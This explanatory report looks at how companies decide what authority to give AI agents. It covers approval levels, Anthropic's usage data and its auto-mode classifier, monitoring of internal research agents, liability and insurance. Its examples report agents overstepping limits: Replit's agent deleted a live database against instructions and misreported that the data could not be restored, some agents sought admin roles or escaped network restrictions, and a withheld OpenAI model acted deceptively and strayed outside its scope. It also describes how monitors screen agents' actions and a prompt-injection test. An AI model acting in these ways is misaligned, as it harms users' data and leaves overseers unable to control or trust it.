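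One can also accept Green's evidence and still think weak oversight is better than none. Michigan's figures partly support this view. When the state reviewed its fraud findings, about 44% of those in which staff had played some part were wrong, compared with 93% of the automated ones. If 93 of every 100 accusations in the first group had also been false before staff saw them, staff would have had to reject about 87 or 88 of those and keep all seven true ones to reach 44%. Most people do far worse than that in experiments on AI advice. Even then, nearly half of the people still accused would have been innocent. The two groups of cases probably differed in other ways, so the staff may not have been that good. Either way, they could have done little to make the accusations trustworthy without replacing the software that produced them.

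## What decides how much authority companies give to AI agents?

Companies tend to give AI agents the most authority where people can easily check the work and undo mistakes, and they give more as staff get used to the agents. Reliability tests matter too, though the company selling the agent usually runs them.

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools, such as running code, sending emails or changing a database. An online shop could give an agent that handles refund requests one of four levels of authority.

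| Authority | What the agent does | When staff can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommends a refund, which an employee then makes | While making the refund |
| Act after approval | Prepares the refund and waits for an employee to approve it | Before the shop pays |
| Act with later review | Pays the refund, which an employee may look at afterwards | After the shop has paid |
| Act alone | Pays the refund, and nobody looks at it | Only if someone complains |

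The shop can use several levels at once, for example by letting the agent pay refunds under $50 on its own and requiring approval for larger ones.

### What companies say

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, which does research for paying sponsors, surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes on their own. Another 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised work or non-core processes.

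More respondents named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge (31%) than output quality (23%). Only 12% said their risk controls were fully in place. The sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation software company Workato, both benefit if companies conclude that they need better infrastructure before they can trust agents.

Companies were trying agents despite their low trust in them. In the same survey, 9% said they had fully deployed agents and half were piloting or exploring uses, while 86% expected investment in agents to rise over the next two years. Proven results don't seem to explain this enthusiasm, because companies that reported benefits said these were smaller than expected. A company can use agents widely without trusting them much if it requires approval for everything they do.

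### What people let agents do

Usage records are better evidence than surveys of how much authority people give AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

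Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. People who stopped trusting it probably never reached 750 sessions, which would make trust seem to grow more with experience than it really does.

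Familiarity probably explains some of the growth in authority. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic argues that the length would have jumped with each new model if capability alone were responsible. The smooth rise isn't conclusive evidence, because users might take weeks to discover what a new model can do. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

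Better performance also seems to have contributed. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself classified which tasks succeeded, and the company's employees may be unusually good at using its product.

In agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Reliability is unlikely to explain this difference, because agents generally fail more often on longer tasks, which would call for more human involvement. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users. If so, agents get more freedom on the tasks where they are least dependable,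 partly because checking every step takes too much effort.

### How much is human approval worth?

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action in Claude Code (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In the new default, auto mode, a classifier (a second piece of AI software) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

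One reason for the change was that users approved 97% of requests. That alone doesn't show they were careless, because most requests were probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
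|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits older research on people who monitor machines.

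The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may have preferred to approve each step. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

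People seem to review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Plans may simply deserve rejection more often, but a company would probably get more from its reviewers by asking them about a few important decisions instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

Tests influenced the switch to auto mode, but most of them measured how well the classifier catches bad actions rather than how reliably the agent does its work. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, but the published figures cover only Claude Code. A classifier that detects a dangerous command may not detect a damaging email.

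The change also shows how much authority a supplier can give an agent by changing a setting. Users who had already chosen a default kept it, and administrators could turn auto mode off, but many customers will never decide whether to use it. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan initially had to opt in. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

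In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is involved.

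Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at level 4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

The index measures how Anthropic divides work between people and Claude, not how often Claude gets it right. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks for the index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the measurement drew on internal records such as Slack messages. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high.

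Software also does nearly all the supervising of individual actions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. That low rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most of the bad decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. Business Today puts the share flagged at one or two per 1,000, so people saw about one in every one to two million transcripts.

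METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, went into Anthropic between August and October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. These findings are consistent with widespread but supervised use, though they don't confirm the 26% figure.

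Outsiders can check little of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say what kinds of evidence were missing.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey about model use, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

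### Work that is easy to check

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public service for developers, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer may take a lot of effort.

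Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI raises productivity most in structured work whose outputs are easy to monitor, with gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Companies therefore have two reasons to use AI in such work first, since they can catch more of its mistakes and earn more from the work it does correctly.

Checks can run short even when each one takes little effort, as happened at the companies Murray describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits how fast Anthropic can work. To keep the same amount of human checking per change, a company in that position has to slow the agents down or hire more reviewers. Otherwise, it can let software do the reviewing or review less.

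Companies also give agents more freedom when they can undo what the agents do. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. These are Claude's estimates from limited context, and the researchers couldn't tell, for example, whether some financial trades were real or simulated. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the company's own systems. Deleting a customer database may be disastrous unless the company has a recent backup.

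### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had written enthusiastically about it days earlier. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

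Lemkin had told the agent to stop acting without approval, but it still had the access it needed to do so. His instruction was only text for the model to interpret. A setting that blocked the agent from the live database would have worked even if the model did not follow any of his instructions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. The company separated the databases that agents use for development from live ones, made it easier to restore data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes reduce the harm when an agent ignores instructions, but they don't make the agent more reliable.

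More recent agents still attempt such things. Anthropic says its classifier stopped an internal agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system and deleting training jobs in progress. Another agent, asked to set up permission to read billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic chose these examples to advertise its classifier, so they don't show how often agents do this or how often the classifier fails to stop them.

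### Who pays for a mistake?

Masad offered Lemkin a refund, but a refund would cover little of the loss for a business that had permanently lost its customer records. Contracts for business software usually cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. The company using an agent therefore bears most of the losses it can't pass on to its own customers.

Courts may stop a company from passing on responsibility for its AI's mistakes. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount later. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies would be unwise to expect those courts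 to blame the chatbot.

A company can insure itself against some of these losses, but insurers have begun to withdraw cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured her, an ordinary liability policy might pay her claim, but under the broadest of these clauses the shop would have to pay. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. These clauses are optional, so many companies still have cover, though some may not have noticed that theirs has changed.

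Insurers are especially worried that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to an AI mistake this year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the mistakes are independent, it will almost certainly pay between $7 million and $13 million, and it can set its prices accordingly. But if all the companies use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average is still $10 million, but a $1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

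Other insurers have started to sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than its initial tests indicated. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when Armilla assessed it and later fell to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. It wouldn't pay merely because the chatbot made a mistake of the kind expected from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, audits agents against its own standard and offers insurance for those that pass.

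Insurance could tie an agent's authority more closely to its measured reliability. An insurer loses money if it overestimates how well an agent works, which gives it a reason to test the agent. The company selling the agent doesn't have that reason. But insurers have few past claims to base their prices on, and testing each customer's agent separately wouldn't remove the risk that all the agents fail at once.

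### Pressure from competitors

Competition can push companies to give agents more authority than they would choose if their rivals gave theirs less. Suppose two companies each make $10 million a year and have people review everything their agents do. A company that drops the review can work faster and take $3 million of profit from a rival that keeps it, but its agents' mistakes will cost it $2 million. The table shows one company's profit depending on whether it and its rival keep or drop the review.

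| | Rival keeps the review | Rival drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the review | $10 million | $7 million |
| Company drops the review | $11 million | $8 million |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns $1 million more by dropping the review. If both drop it, neither takes business from the other, and each earns $8 million instead of $10 million. If mistakes cost $4 million instead of $2 million, each earns more by keeping the review. Liability can therefore counteract competition, as long as companies expect to pay for the harm.

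It is hard to tell how much competition matters. Anthropic says it would expect its measurements, including the index of Claude's research work, to change if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that its current practice depends partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which other companies would notice. But the most productive teams may have adopted it first, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

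Competition can also favour caution if customers can compare how safe products are. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode includes results from an outside firm's test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automated check. Anthropic commissioned the test and chose to publish it, and OpenAI had updated its check before the results were published. Still, a customer who believed the results would have a reason to give Claude more authority.

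### OpenAI withholds a more capable model

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It had designed the model to do more complex tasks with less human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that internal tests found the model better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

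Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and describing its work to the user.

Inaccurate reports are a particular problem when people review an agent's work afterwards, because reviewers often start with the agent's own account. Lemkin might have lost his data for good if he had believed the Replit agent's claim that he couldn't restore it. A company can keep separate logs of every action, but someone then has to read them, which removes much of the saving from delegation.

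Persistence can make an agent both more useful and more dangerous. Suppose an employee asks an agent to collect last month's sales figures, but the file needs a password. An agent that gives up immediately isn't much help. It would be doing its job if it looked for another copy in the same folder, but it would go too far if it found a colleague's password and logged in as her. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing tasks it might otherwise have abandoned, and Jain said this was difficult to balance against keeping an agent within its permitted scope.

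OpenAI had reasons for caution besides the test results. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. OpenAI had also paused some work with its most capable models after another agent got around network restrictions in September. Another incident after a public release could have driven away customers or brought tighter regulation. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without these incidents.

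OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to publish about them. If it had released the model, customers would have known that it was better at complex tasks, but they might have learned that it was less reliable at staying within limits only after giving it access to their own systems. The company said it would investigate what had gone wrong and continue to develop the underlying model.
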